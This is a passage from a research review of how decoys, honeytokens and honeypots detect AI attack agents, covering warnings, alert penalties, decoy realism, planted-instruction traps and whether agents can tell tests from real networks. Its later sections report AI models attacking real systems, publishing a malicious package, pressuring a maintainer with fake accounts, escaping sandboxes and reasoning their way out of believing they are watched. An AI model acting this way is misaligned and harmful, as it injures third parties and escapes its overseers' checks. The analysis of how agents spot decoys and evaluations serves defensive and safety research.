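Among participants who faced decoys, those who were warned set off their first alert sooner, after 12 minutes on average compared with 21. They also set off more alerts in total, about 19,700 each compared with 12,100. Nearly all of these alerts came from light contact, such as scanning the network. Serious contact was less common among warned participants. Of the 30 who were warned, 11 tried to log in to a decoy at least once, compared with 22 of the 30 who were not.

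Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think logins fell from 22 to 11 because the warned participants progressed more slowly, and the other evidence supports this explanation over deliberate avoidance of decoys. EternalBlue attempts on real machines fell by 70% between the same two groups, so the warned participants also did less to real targets. They chose decoys as targets for the attack tool Metasploit more often, 3.4 times on average compared with 1.7. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for fakes.

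The researchers think the warned participants set off alerts sooner because they went looking for the deception. One participant wrote, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception." In an earlier pilot study, the organisers told people specifically to expect decoy systems, and those people started more slowly. A vague warning may lead people to explore, while a specific one may make them cautious, though the two studies differed in other ways too.

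Participants also had little reason to be careful. They were told to act as a spying group that should not endanger its future operations, but nothing happened to them when they set off an alert. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues expect attackers who face real consequences to behave differently. Participants also had only one day, though more than half of them said that a typical job takes a week or more.

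### Warnings in an agent's prompt

For an AI agent, a deception warning can be a single sentence in the prompt. In an early example from Tracebit, *Canaries in the Era of Generative AI*, Cox (2025) asked Gemini Flash 2.5 which of several cloud resources to attack. A reminder that one might be a honeypot reversed the model's advice. This was one exchange with one model, and it involved no attack.

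Tracebit reports that in its June 2026 benchmark, warning agents that deception might be present cut full compromise from 20% of runs to 3%. The figures cover ten models and 599 scored runs. If half of those runs included the warning, full compromise fell from about 60 runs in 300 to 9 in 300, a difference far too large to put down to chance.

The reason for the drop is less clear. Tracebit's announcements don't report how often warned and unwarned agents tripped decoys. The warned agents may have recognized the decoys and worked around them. They may also have distrusted real passwords, stopped early or spent so long checking that they ran out of time. Full compromise is also a demanding standard. In a later study, Tracebit defined it as administrator access plus a lasting way back into the account, the highest of five levels of impact. By that definition, an agent that stole data and then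 stopped would count the same as one that did nothing.

Results for each of the benchmark's four conditions would help explain the drop. If some runs had no decoys, as in Tularosa, a large drop in those runs would have to come from caution about real assets or a general reluctance to continue. A drop only in runs with decoys would suggest that the warning changed how agents dealt with decoys.

The agents' other instructions may also have affected how they used the warning. If the June prompt asked for stealth, as the prompt in the later study did, the agents would have learned from a warning about decoys that opening things could defeat that goal. The same warning might have less effect on an agent that wasn't told to stay hidden.

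hrbrmstr describes a large drop for Claude Opus 4.7 in particular and notes that Tracebit's result conflicts with the written Honeyquest test, in which models took most of the bait. The conflict may be smaller than it looks. Honeyquest asked every model to mark suspected traps, so all of them had in effect received a warning, and there was no unwarned group for comparison. The models might have taken even more bait without it. The two studies also measured different things, since an agent can fall for many decoys and still give up before it controls the whole account.

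hrbrmstr suggests that if Tracebit's finding holds up, defenders could benefit from disclosing that they use decoys. They don't write the attacker's prompt, though, and an attacker who learns that warnings reduce success can leave them out. Defenders would have to put the message in the network itself. Tracebit's fake security report did this and led agents to abandon real targets, but it made specific false claims about which assets were decoys, so a general notice might have a much weaker effect.

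### When is it rational to stay away?

Whether an attacker should avoid a suspected decoy depends on what the real asset would be worth and what a mistake would cost. Xie and colleagues turned this into a scoring rule for an agent choosing which computers to attack:

*r* = *bV* − (1 − *b*)*P*

Here *b* is a score from 0 to 1 for how genuine the computer looks, *V* is its value as a target, and *P* is the penalty for entering a honeypot. The agent should enter only if *r* is above zero, so *b* must exceed *P* / (*V* + *P*). This is the earlier password calculation written in terms of *b*.

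The researchers set *V* to the standard severity rating of the computer's vulnerability divided by ten, so a critical vulnerability rated 9.8 gives *V* = 0.98. They set *P* at 0.438. At these values, the agent should enter if *b* is above 0.31. If *P* were 5, the threshold would be 0.84.

Xie and colleagues, however, calculated the penalty of 0.438 only from model fees, using the average amount an agent spent inside a honeypot before a simple stopping rule ended the attempt. The penalty doesn't account for getting caught, even though an alert might end the whole attack. The rule that uses this penalty also subtracts money from a severity rating, so the threshold depends on the units. In cents instead of dollars, the penalty would be 43.8, and the threshold would rise from 0.31 to 0.98.

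If an alert ended the attack, a more realistic penalty would include everything the attacker still hoped to gain. That could be a lot in the first few minutes and almost nothing once the attacker has copied the data, so the same agent might reasonably avoid a suspicious password at the start of an attack and try it at the end.

The score *b* also isn't a calibrated probability, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that about 80% of computers with that score are real. The score measures whether a computer's responses look more like those of known honeypots or known real machines, and it doesn't account for how common honeypots are. In a company where only 1% of servers are honeypots, a server with a score of 0.5 could still be very likely to be real.

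The formula for *b* limits it to about 0.88, even for a computer that looks perfectly genuine. If none of the underlying similarity scores are negative, the limit is about 0.73. In that case, an agent with a penalty of 5 and a threshold of 0.84 might refuse to enter any computer. The thresholds show how the penalty affects a decision, but not how confident a real attacker would need to be.

In the experiment, the 0.31 threshold never decided whether the agent entered a computer with a critical vulnerability, because the software had already rejected every computer with *b* below 0.5, and *r* is positive for every remaining computer with a critical vulnerability. The penalty could rule out a computer only if its vulnerability had a severity rating below 4.4. Otherwise, it only affected the order in which the agent tried the remaining computers.

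### The 20-computer experiment

Xie and colleagues tested the rule on their network of 8 honeypots and 12 real but vulnerable machines. The full method checked each machine before the agent entered, ranked those that passed, and checked again once the agent was inside. Each machine's ranking score was *r* minus an amount that grew as the agent spent more on that machine. They gave the agent between $1 and $5 for model fees and ran each budget three times. The table compares the full method with choosing targets at random.

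| Budget | Real machines entered, full method | Real machines entered, random choice | Honeypots entered, full method | Honeypots entered, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 33% | 38% |
| $2 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 27% | 41% |
| $3 | 2.33 | 1.66 | 41% | 58% |
| $4 | 2.66 | 1.66 | 58% | 58% |
| $5 | 3.66 | 2.33 | 58% | 58% |

With a $5 budget, the full method broke into 11 real machines over three runs, compared with 9 for a method that split the budget equally among the machines and 7 for random choice. The full method came close to the limit of 12, since this agent could break into only four per run. The ordering is plausible, but a lead of two machines over the equal split is weak evidence for it.

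The full method entered fewer honeypots than random choice on small budgets, but just as many on the two largest. Xie and colleagues explain that an agent with a larger budget gets further down its ranked list of targets and eventually reaches the honeypots that the first check couldn't identify. Ranking targets can delay contact with a decoy without preventing it. If the defender needs only one alert, the delay helps the attacker only if the attack finishes before that contact.

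Ranking by severity alone put an average of 3.00 real machines in the top five, compared with 3.75 for random order. An agent that picks the most vulnerable-looking target may therefore be drawn towards honeypots. The average rose to 4.50 with the genuineness score and 4.83 with the full formula.

Most of the savings came after the agent had entered a honeypot. Without a stopping rule, each honeypot cost an average of $0.50 in model fees. The second check cut this by nearly 92%, to about $0.04. The saving could be much smaller elsewhere, because the check relied partly on the fact that outgoing connections from these honeypots were blocked.

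The saving also gives the agent less reason to avoid honeypots under the study's own rule. If a honeypot costs only $0.04, the threshold for a critical vulnerability falls from 0.31 to 0.04, and the agent should enter almost anything. That makes sense for an attacker who only wants to save on fees, but it would be a serious mistake for one who wants to stay hidden, because entering sets off the alert and leaving quickly doesn't cancel it.

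In another version of the test, Xie and colleagues stopped lowering a machine's priority as the agent spent more of its budget on it. The agent entered no honeypots, but it used up its budget on a few targets and got into only one real machine in three runs. The researchers warn against counting the lack of honeypot entries as success at avoiding deception. The same caution applies to a warned agent that trips fewer decoys, unless it also keeps making progress against real targets.

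### What a test without a penalty can show

If a test doesn't penalize the agent for triggering an alert, it can show whether decoys would catch an attacker that doesn't mind setting them off. This is useful because some attackers may expect to finish before anyone responds. But the test can't show whether the same agent would avoid the decoys if it had a reason to.

Suppose two agents each find ten passwords, one of which is a decoy, and each real password is worth 1 point. The first agent can't tell them apart and gives every password a 90% chance of being real. The second gives the real ones a 98% chance and the decoy a 20% chance. Without a penalty for tripping the decoy, both agents should try all ten passwords, so both trip it. With a penalty of 1 point, the first agent should still try everything, while the second should skip only the decoy. With a penalty of 10 points, the first agent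 should try nothing, while the second should still use the nine real passwords.

A penalty can deter agents only if they know about it. In one Ghifiardi experiment, any agent that used a fake key was cut off, but the agents still used it in 19 of 20 sessions. The paper doesn't indicate that they knew this would happen, and every session began with a new conversation, so they couldn't learn from earlier ones. The result therefore shows how small models acted under an unannounced penalty, but not how they would respond to one they knew about. Experiencing the penalty may not be enough to deter them either, since some agents in Ghifiardi's group tests tried the same key again after losing access.

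In a better experiment, researchers would tell agents the penalty for triggering an alert and raise it in steps, with similar real and fake assets in the same network. If agents used fewer decoys as the penalty rose but kept using the real assets, that would be good evidence that they could tell the two apart. If they used both less, the penalty would only have made them more cautious.

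## Do more realistic decoys work better?

A penalty for setting off alerts gives an agent a reason to avoid decoys, but the agent also has to be able to tell which assets are decoys. Defenders can make that harder with more realistic decoys. In the closest test of this so far, an agent that knew it might face honeypots detected the crudest ones in 97 to 99% of runs and the most realistic one in 38%. There is much less evidence that realism matters against an agent that isn't looking for decoys.

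### Four kinds of realism

A decoy can be realistic in at least four ways. It can follow the protocol correctly, responding to messages, including malformed ones, as the software it imitates would. It can stay consistent over a long session, so that a file the intruder saved is still there ten commands later. It can fit the surrounding organisation, with a name, software version and location that match those of its neighbours. It can also show signs of past use, such as documents, logs and recent access dates.

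| Kind of realism | Fingerprints it removes | Fingerprints it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Correct protocol behaviour | Default banners; odd replies to malformed messages | Empty folders; a name unlike any nearby |
| Consistency over a long session | Lost files; fixed tables; contradictory replies | Default settings; no trace of users |
| Fit with the organisation | Odd names, versions and locations | Faulty replies; old access dates |
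| Signs of past use | Empty folders; missing history; old access dates | Faulty replies; an implausible location |

None of these removes the signs that come from a honeypot's purpose. A honeypot that accepts almost any password or blocks outgoing connections may still look suspicious, however realistic its contents are.

A honeytoken has no session to keep consistent, so its realism depends mostly on how well it fits its surroundings and whether it shows signs of past use. Cox says Tracebit uses a language model to study a customer's cloud account and suggest names for decoys, which then go into templates that people have already reviewed. For well-known companies, the model sometimes used product names from its training data that appeared nowhere else in the account. Reminding the model to rely mainly on the account often corrected this.

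Consistency probably matters more against AI agents than against older attack software. Xie and colleagues point out that a fixed script may keep attacking a honeypot it has selected, whereas an agent can use each new response to reconsider whether the target is worth attacking. An agent can therefore stop attacking a honeypot that passed its first check.

The right level of realism also depends on the attacker. Bridges and colleagues argue that using a language model to write a honeypot's replies may be an unnecessary expense against a simple bot and still won't trick an intelligent human. They ask which attackers these honeypots are meant for. AI agents are a plausible answer, because they explore more than a bot and may be easier to fool than a skilled person.

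### Honeypots at different levels of fidelity

In Honeyval, the test by Vero and colleagues, agents detected honeypots powered by a language model much less often than rule-based ones. They also sent more requests to the language-model honeypots, an average of 78.5 compared with 30.7 for the rule-based ones.

Vero and colleagues measured fidelity by testing whether each honeypot did what the imitated application's specification required. The five language models they used passed between 71% and 97.5% of the tests, but they found no clear relationship between these scores and how often agents detected the honeypots. For example, the Gemini 3 Flash agent flagged the most faithful honeypot in 15% of runs, and both the second most faithful and the least faithful in 28%.

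A relationship does appear when the decoys vary more in realism. Vero and colleagues also tested ten honeypot versions against one agent, Gemini CLI. Some versions used the whole session so far to generate each reply, while others used earlier requests only when a second model flagged them as relevant. Others used fixed templates for some replies or reused replies saved from earlier experiments. The last two versions came from Trapster, an existing honeypot framework that wasn't designed to imitate these applications closely.

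| Honeypot | Tests passed | Detected by agent | Requests per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, whole session | 97% | 38% | 83 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, some templates | 96% | 41% | 80 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, saved replies | 81% | 59% | 77 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, partial history | 61% | 66% | 110 |
| DiffusionGemma, whole session | 89% | 50% | 82 |
| DiffusionGemma, some templates | 59% | 51% | 80 |
| DiffusionGemma, saved replies | 81% | 79% | 79 |
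| DiffusionGemma, partial history | 28% | 82% | 130 |
| Trapster, language model | 11% | 99% | 44 |
| Trapster, fixed rules | 6% | 97% | 47 |

Across the ten versions, honeypots that passed more tests were generally harder to detect (the correlation is about −0.88, or about −0.7 without the two Trapster versions). This is the best available evidence that realism makes honeypots harder to recognize, though the versions also differed in speed and in how they handled earlier requests.

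Gemini CLI's 38% detection rate for the best honeypot is only slightly higher than the 26 to 32% of real applications it wrongly flagged in other tests. Because Gemini CLI already had trouble telling this honeypot from a real application, further improvements could hardly have helped against that agent.

The consistency of a honeypot's replies seems to matter separately from their speed. Saved replies raised detection from 38% to 59% for the Gemini 3 Flash honeypot without making it slower, and from 50% to 79% for the DiffusionGemma honeypot even though its typical response time fell from 0.6 to 0.2 seconds. Detection may have risen because a reply saved from one session can contradict what the agent has already seen in another, but Vero and colleagues didn't test this.

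The table also shows why the number of requests an agent sends is a poor measure of whether it has recognized a honeypot. The two versions with partial history received the most requests, yet the agent detected them in 66% and 82% of runs. When the researchers told their honeypots to convince agents that the application was secure, requests rose from 78.5 to 101.9 and detection rose from 24% to 45%, averaged across all agents and honeypots. An agent may send more requests because it is testing whether the application is a honeypot.

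### Decoys that adapt to the attacker

In *AgentTrap*, a language model writes the decoy's replies using the real application's current state and what the agent has done so far. As the agent goes further, the replies contain stronger hints of a weakness. Eventually they include a fake requirement to supply an API key, which is meant to trick the agent into revealing the one it uses to access its own model.

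The experiment paired eight attacking agents with two models each and ran each pairing three times, for 48 runs per condition. Attacks on the real target succeeded in 46 runs with no defence, 44 with a fixed decoy, 43 with replies that escalated on a fixed schedule, and 38 with AgentTrap. The fixed schedule captured the agent's key in 5 runs, and AgentTrap captured it in 9.

AgentTrap's advantage over the fixed decoy is weak evidence that adapting works better. Even if all the runs were independent, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The whole difference comes from two of the sixteen pairings, both using the small DeepSeek-V4-Flash model. In the other fourteen, attacks succeeded in 38 of 42 runs under each defence. In all six runs of those two pairings, the agent handed over its key and failed to reach the real target, so the request for a key may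 have mattered more than the decoy's realism.

The paper measured attack success, tokens, time and captured keys, but not how often agents recognized the decoy. In the transcripts, the researchers found that the Claude models in three of the agents recognized the attempt to steal a key and refused. Another agent, Strix, couldn't have handed over its key because its tools ran in a sandbox without access to the key. So an agent may keep its key without recognizing anything. Even an agent that refuses may not have concluded that the server is a decoy, because a real server can also make a malicious request.

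### Decoys planned from source code

Roh and colleagues tried to make decoys fit the application they protect. One AI agent read the application's source code and settings and listed up to ten places an attacker might target. A second agent used the list to design fake pages, hints and honeytokens. Software then checked, among other things, that no decoy page reused an address from the real application. Planning cost a median of $2.0 to $2.4 per application, depending on the experiment, and took 7 to 16 minutes.

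The experiment doesn't show whether this careful fit caused the large drop in successful attacks, because it had no group with generic decoys and none in which the defender only blocked the same attackers. Software also moved attackers to an isolated copy of the application, which could protect the original even if the decoys were unconvincing.

A second version of the defence added new decoys during the attack. On the 51 tasks with valid runs of both versions, the ARTEX attacker reported a fake secret as genuine 10 times against the original version and 17 times against the second, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.17). The second version also changed the rules for redirecting attackers, so even a clearer difference couldn't have been attributed to the new decoys alone.

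Roh and colleagues examined ARTEX's findings and final reports for signs of recognition, but they didn't measure recognition during the attack. In 18 of the 55 runs in which their software extracted a fake secret, the secret appeared only in raw output, and ARTEX never recorded it as a finding. ARTEX may have overlooked the secret in these runs, so they aren't evidence of recognition.

ARTEX became suspicious when it found inconsistencies. For example, it decided that a leaked password was a decoy because the login failed. The source code helped the defender choose suitable names and locations, but it didn't make the fake credentials work.

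### Exploiting weaknesses of language models

Some decoys depend more on how a language model handles text than on looking real. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presented Mantis, a set of fake services with deliberate, well-known weaknesses. When an agent broke into one, the next reply contained instructions, invisible to a person viewing it, that were meant to trap the agent in a pointless loop or make it give the defender access to the attacker's computer. The method was more than 95% effective against agents running on models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers chose weaknesses common in hacking exercises because models are likely to have seen them in training. They wanted the decoys to be more tempting than the real services, even if that made them less typical.

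In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) tested a broader set of 15 techniques, most of which don't give the agent instructions. Their tool, CHeaT, plants misleading text in ordinary places such as logs and settings files. For example, it may plant a statement that all known vulnerabilities have been fixed, or a loop of files that each refer the agent to the next for a password.

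Across three attack programs and four models, the techniques succeeded 55 to 68% of the time on average, depending on the model. For misleading text, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues counted a success when the agent added the false information to its notes. This shows that the agent took in the claim, but doesn't directly measure whether it could recognize the text as a decoy. They also ran PentestGPT with GPT-4o on 11 practice machines. It found a way in during 19 of 33 runs without the defence and none of 33 with it. The agent never found a way into three of the machines even without the defence, so these runs can show protection for at most eight of the 11 machines the paper claims to have protected.

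Later models seem to resist planted instructions better. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues had already found that phrasing their traps as instructions generally made them less effective, often because the model noticed the manipulation. When Vero and colleagues had their honeypots try such instructions, the attempts often failed, and average detection of the honeypots rose from 24% to 50%. In one pairing, the agent's requests per run fell from 57 to fewer than two. This was partly because the honeypots also inserted the instructions into replies to harmless requests, which made them less faithful imitations of real systems.

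In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini and colleagues write that developers increasingly train models and build harnesses to resist planted instructions. The researchers therefore built traps from real, working services that require useful information from the agent as a normal step. For example, a deployment service might require a written record of a change before it releases credentials, and the agent's writing style then helps identify its model. This makes realism important again, because the request has to look like something the service would need.

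This resistance doesn't extend to all planted text. Tracebit found in July 2026 that its "context bombs", text that triggers a model's own safety restrictions, cut the share of runs reaching full administrator access from 57% to 5%. The text is conspicuously out of place, but it doesn't need to look ordinary to work. Tracebit hadn't tested OpenAI's models or models whose safety training had been removed, so attackers may be able to get around it by using those.

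### Is obvious bait good enough?

If agents readily take obvious bait, defenders may have little reason to make decoys more realistic. *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026), by Thinkst, a company that sells canaries, argues that canaries work because "they exploit an attacker's objectives". An intruder who wants access to a cloud account will find a cloud key hard to resist. The Honeyquest results in *Hacking the Hackers* fit this view, since models attacked the most conspicuous passwords and keys at least 83% of the time. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues found that models often followed a link even when its address identified it as a trap.

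Agents can also miss clues that a system is a decoy. In seven of the runs by Roh and colleagues, ARTEX's commands or output included container names that distinguished the isolated copy from the real application. ARTEX showed no sign in its reports of realizing that it was attacking a copy. But the names were only short abbreviations, and ARTEX had no instructions to look for them. Cordeiro and colleagues note that none of the attack frameworks they examined had an explicit way to check whether a service was a decoy.

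The counterargument is that obvious bait works only on agents that don't know to expect decoys or have no reason to avoid them. By the earlier calculation, an attacker should use a suspicious password only if its chance of being fake is below a threshold, which falls as the penalty for an alert rises. Suppose an agent thinks a crude decoy is 80% likely to be fake and a realistic one 30% likely. With no penalty, it should try both. If the penalty is nine times the value of the password, the threshold is 10% and it should try neither. Realism changes its decision only when the penalty is in between. For example, if the penalty equals the password's value, the threshold is 50%, so the agent should try only the realistic decoy.

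Good evidence supports the part of the reply about informed agents. In Honeyval, agents warned that an application might be a honeypot detected most of the rule-based ones. The warning didn't make them much worse at attacking real applications. Claude Code's success rate rose from 92.5% to 98.8% with the warning, while Gemini CLI's fell from 91.2% to 88.8%. But the unwarned agents had no option to report a honeypot, so the experiment doesn't show how much the warning improved recognition.

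An informed agent can also become too suspicious to be useful. When Ayzenshteyn and colleagues told GPT-4o about their traps and instructed it to avoid them, the traps' success rate fell from 84% to 1%, but the model also flagged 94% of harmless items. A vote among several detection methods gave a better balance, with 14% of traps succeeding and 25% of harmless items flagged. At that 14% rate, an agent that met ten independent traps would fall for at least one about 78% of the time. Ten similar traps would probably catch it less often, because a model that recognizes one may also recognize the others.

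The argument about penalties is still untested, because no experiment has varied both the penalty and the decoy's realism. For now, obvious bait is a reasonable choice against agents that don't avoid setting off alerts, and realism is more useful against agents that expect decoys and try to stay hidden. Defenders don't know which kind they will face, so they have a reason to use both. Cox suggests a variety of decoys, including some that look like honeypots. But even a perfect imitation may go untouched if it lies off the agent's path, as Ghifiardi found with optional decoys.

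### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have tested the same agent on one decoy while varying only one kind of realism at a time. Honeyval's ten versions come closest, but they changed several things at once. They also covered only replies from a web application, so they don't test whether a fitting name or signs of past use would make a honeytoken more convincing.

A better experiment could place one decoy in a fixed position on the agent's path and include or leave out each of the four kinds of realism, giving sixteen versions. Researchers would need a matching real asset to measure false alarms, and a record of whether the agent recognized the decoy and whether the agent tripped it. They could then repeat the experiment with a warning, a penalty or both.

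The experiment wouldn't have to be very large. With 17 runs of each version, or 272 in total, researchers could compare the 136 runs that had a given kind of realism with the 136 that didn't. If leaving out that realism raised recognition from 24% to 40%, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more runs to find out whether the effect of one kind of realism depends on another, for example whether a convincing history helps only when the decoy's replies are also consistent.

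## Is spotting a decoy the same as knowing that one is being tested?

Spotting a decoy is different from knowing that one is being tested, although one clue can suggest both. An agent that judges a password to be fake has a belief about one asset, while evaluation awareness is a belief about the agent's own situation, such as that testers built the whole network. Finding a decoy doesn't imply a test, because companies also plant decoys in real networks. Testers can also leave decoys out and build a network in which every password works.

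Suspecting a decoy and suspecting a test give an agent different reasons to act. On a real network, an intruder that suspects a trap has to consider the consequences of setting off an alert. An agent that suspects a test may decide that an alert harms nobody and touch the decoy anyway, or leave it alone because it thinks someone is grading its conduct. It may even be more likely to go after the asset, because the designer of a capture-the-flag exercise has usually hidden a way in, and an oddly convenient password could be the intended solution.

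Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) describes using honeytokens to detect and stop agents that exceed their scope or escape their sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what the agents can reach). An agent that finds a fake key during ordinary work may therefore have found one of a company's safeguards.

### How much one decoy reveals

Suppose an agent has broken into a network and isn't sure what kind of network it is. It then finds an administrator's password in a plain text file with an obvious name. The table gives invented figures for what the agent believed beforehand and how likely it was to find such a file on each kind of network.

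| Kind of network | Belief before | Chance of finding such a file | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, without decoys | 30% | 2% | 1.7% |
| Real, with decoys | 20% | 20% | 11.6% |
| Test | 50% | 60% | 86.7% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. Multiplying each starting belief by the chance of finding the file gives 0.006, 0.04 and 0.3, which add up to 0.346. The test accounts for 0.3 of that, or 87%, so finding one crude file raises the agent's belief that it is being tested from 50% to 87%.

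The agent should be much less sure that the file is a decoy than that the network is a test. Suppose such a file is always a decoy in a company that uses decoys and never one in a company that doesn't. In a test, suppose it is equally likely to be a decoy or a way in that the testers left on purpose. The probability that this file is a decoy is then (0.04 + 0.15) / 0.346, or about 55%. The agent could reasonably write that it is almost certainly in a test and still be undecided about whether the password is a decoy.

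An ordinary-looking decoy doesn't change how likely the agent thinks it is that it's being tested. If the agent is equally likely to find the asset in all three kinds of network, that probability stays at 50%. A crude decoy may reveal both that it is a decoy and that the agent is being tested, so testers have two reasons to make decoys realistic.

The result also depends on how common and how crude decoys are in real companies. If companies with decoys were as likely as testers to plant such an obvious file (60%), finding one would raise the agent's belief that it is in a test to only 70%. If, in addition, nearly all real networks had decoys, so that the agent started with beliefs of 5% for a real network without decoys, 45% for a real network with them and 50% for a test, finding the file would raise its belief in a test to only 53%. CISA's guidance could make decoys more common in real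 networks, though a model trained on older descriptions of those networks might not account for the change.

### Clues to a test that don't involve decoys

In *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put an open-source agent called OpenClaw on their own research platform and told it to find out how and why they had deployed it. At first they blocked all outside connections except those to the language models it needed.

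OpenClaw identified the institute from names in the network settings and certificates, and worked out an employee's full name from a username. It also obtained a list of more than a thousand customized models and used their names to reconstruct a timeline of the institute's research. It combined these details with its prior knowledge of the institute to infer that it was in an evaluation. The researchers hid more information after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover it.

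Removing every detail may not work either, because an empty environment can itself suggest a test, as UK AISI points out. Emptiness is also a sign of a crude honeypot, as are blocked outside connections. An agent that notices either sign can't tell from it alone whether it has found a single decoy in a real company's network or is inside an entirely artificial network. Convincing pocket litter could make both decoys and artificial networks harder to spot.

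The experiment shows what an agent can discover when discovery is its only task, but an agent busy with an attack might not look. Still, models sometimes work out unprompted that they are being tested. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 2 of 1,266 tasks on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches. The model identified the benchmark and decrypted the answer key. It began to consider benchmarks after hundreds of failed searches, so those failures seem to have been the clue.

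### How often models suspect a test

Recent models very often consider that they might be in a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The institute's technical report on the same work, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

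The 96% figure measures how often the model considered that it might be in a test, not how well it distinguishes tests from real work. Suppose the model also raised this possibility in 90% of real tasks (an invented figure). Its suspicion would then multiply the odds that it was in a test by only about 1.07. To measure recognition, testers also need to know how often the model suspects a test during real work.

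Anthropic uses a stricter definition in its own figures for Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a blog post, summarizes the system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's tests. An AI investigator examined the model's internal activity in each transcript from an automated audit of its behavior, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 means the investigator linked the model's belief that it was being tested to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

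cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior, in either size or direction. This is a serious gap. A model that refuses a harmful request because it suspects a test, and one that grants the request because it thinks nothing is real, could get the same score.

These figures also cover suspicion of tests in general. Recent system cards don't appear to report how often a model suspected a trap during a cyber evaluation, or what it did next. The 43% therefore can't show whether Mythos 5.2 would recognize a honeytoken, and neither could a low rate.

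### When models take real systems for a test

Models also make the opposite mistake. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during capture-the-flag exercises. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 found that a simulated employee regularly installed a package that didn't yet exist on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It then spent most of the session publishing a malicious package under that name, which required a long search for an email address that PyPI would accept. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before PyPI removed it. Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated, even though it had written early on that PyPI's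 protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet".

Anthropic then checked whether the model could have interpreted the evidence correctly. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident in isolation and asked whether the result came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the results as real. During the incident, the model had clearly treated only three results, about 1%, as signs of the real internet. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%.

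The gap between 79% and 1% probably overstates the bias. The researchers asked the copies a direct question, whereas the original had to raise it unprompted. Unlike the copies, the original had also been told that everything was simulated, so it had good reason to start out confident. Its confidence should still have faded. If an agent is 99% sure it is in a test and then sees five independent signs that are each three times as likely on the real internet as in a test, its confidence should fall to about 29%.

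An internal research model spent about 50,000 tokens deliberating over whether the internet was real, and decided that it was in a sealed replica of the whole internet. A perfect replica would produce the same signs as the real internet, so no sign could count against this idea. The model's mistake was to treat such an enormous replica as plausible. When the researchers replayed the deliberation, the model concluded in 75% of replays that it was in a simulation. In the original run, it later attacked unrelated companies' systems, which it took for other contestants' targets.

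Anthropic believes that the fifteen systems that installed Mythos 5's package all belonged to security companies, which install new packages on isolated machines to see whether they are malicious. These machines resemble honeypots in that defenders set them up to observe hostile software. Mythos 5 recognized the scanning equipment but attributed it to the test, calling it a realistic simulation, whereas a cautious intruder would have concluded that real defenders were watching. Mythos 5 then entered a security company's live database using login details that one scanner had leaked.

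Knowing that a system is real doesn't always stop a model from attacking it either. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so its main mistake was thinking it had permission.

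A separate incident at the AI Security Institute had a different cause, because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The institute found no resulting real-world harm.

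The institute's researchers recreated the incident in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently gave invalid reasons for calling its targets simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5. A false belief about being in a test therefore can't fully explain the attacks.

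### Siren and the search for realism

If models act differently in tests, one response is to make the tests look more like ordinary work. Siren, which Anthropic released in November 2026, tries to do this for temptation scenarios, the other kind of "honeypot". *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes giving an agent a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and placing something useful just outside it.

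Much of the realism comes from the sandboxes. Siren has 26, built with several kinds of isolation software, such as containers and virtual machines, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). The tasks are ordinary system maintenance, and the bait may be a file, a password or a simulated internet service. The instructions sometimes add urgency but never include a request or permission to leave the sandbox. To escape, the agent has to find and cross an actual boundary rather than respond to a written description of one. A second, hardened sandbox surrounds the first so that a successful escape can't affect real systems.

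The tests cover more than 1,700 scenarios and distinguish three levels of behavior: reaching outside or trying to, using what is there, and using it without a reasonable justification. 杨 reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached or tried to reach outside in 21 to 32% of scenarios, but used something there without justification in only 0.6 to 1.6%, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. A *Wired* extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026) gives 0.6 to 1.6% as the rate at which newer models "fell for the honeypot". This makes the models sound more cautious than they were, since they reached or tried to reach outside far more often.

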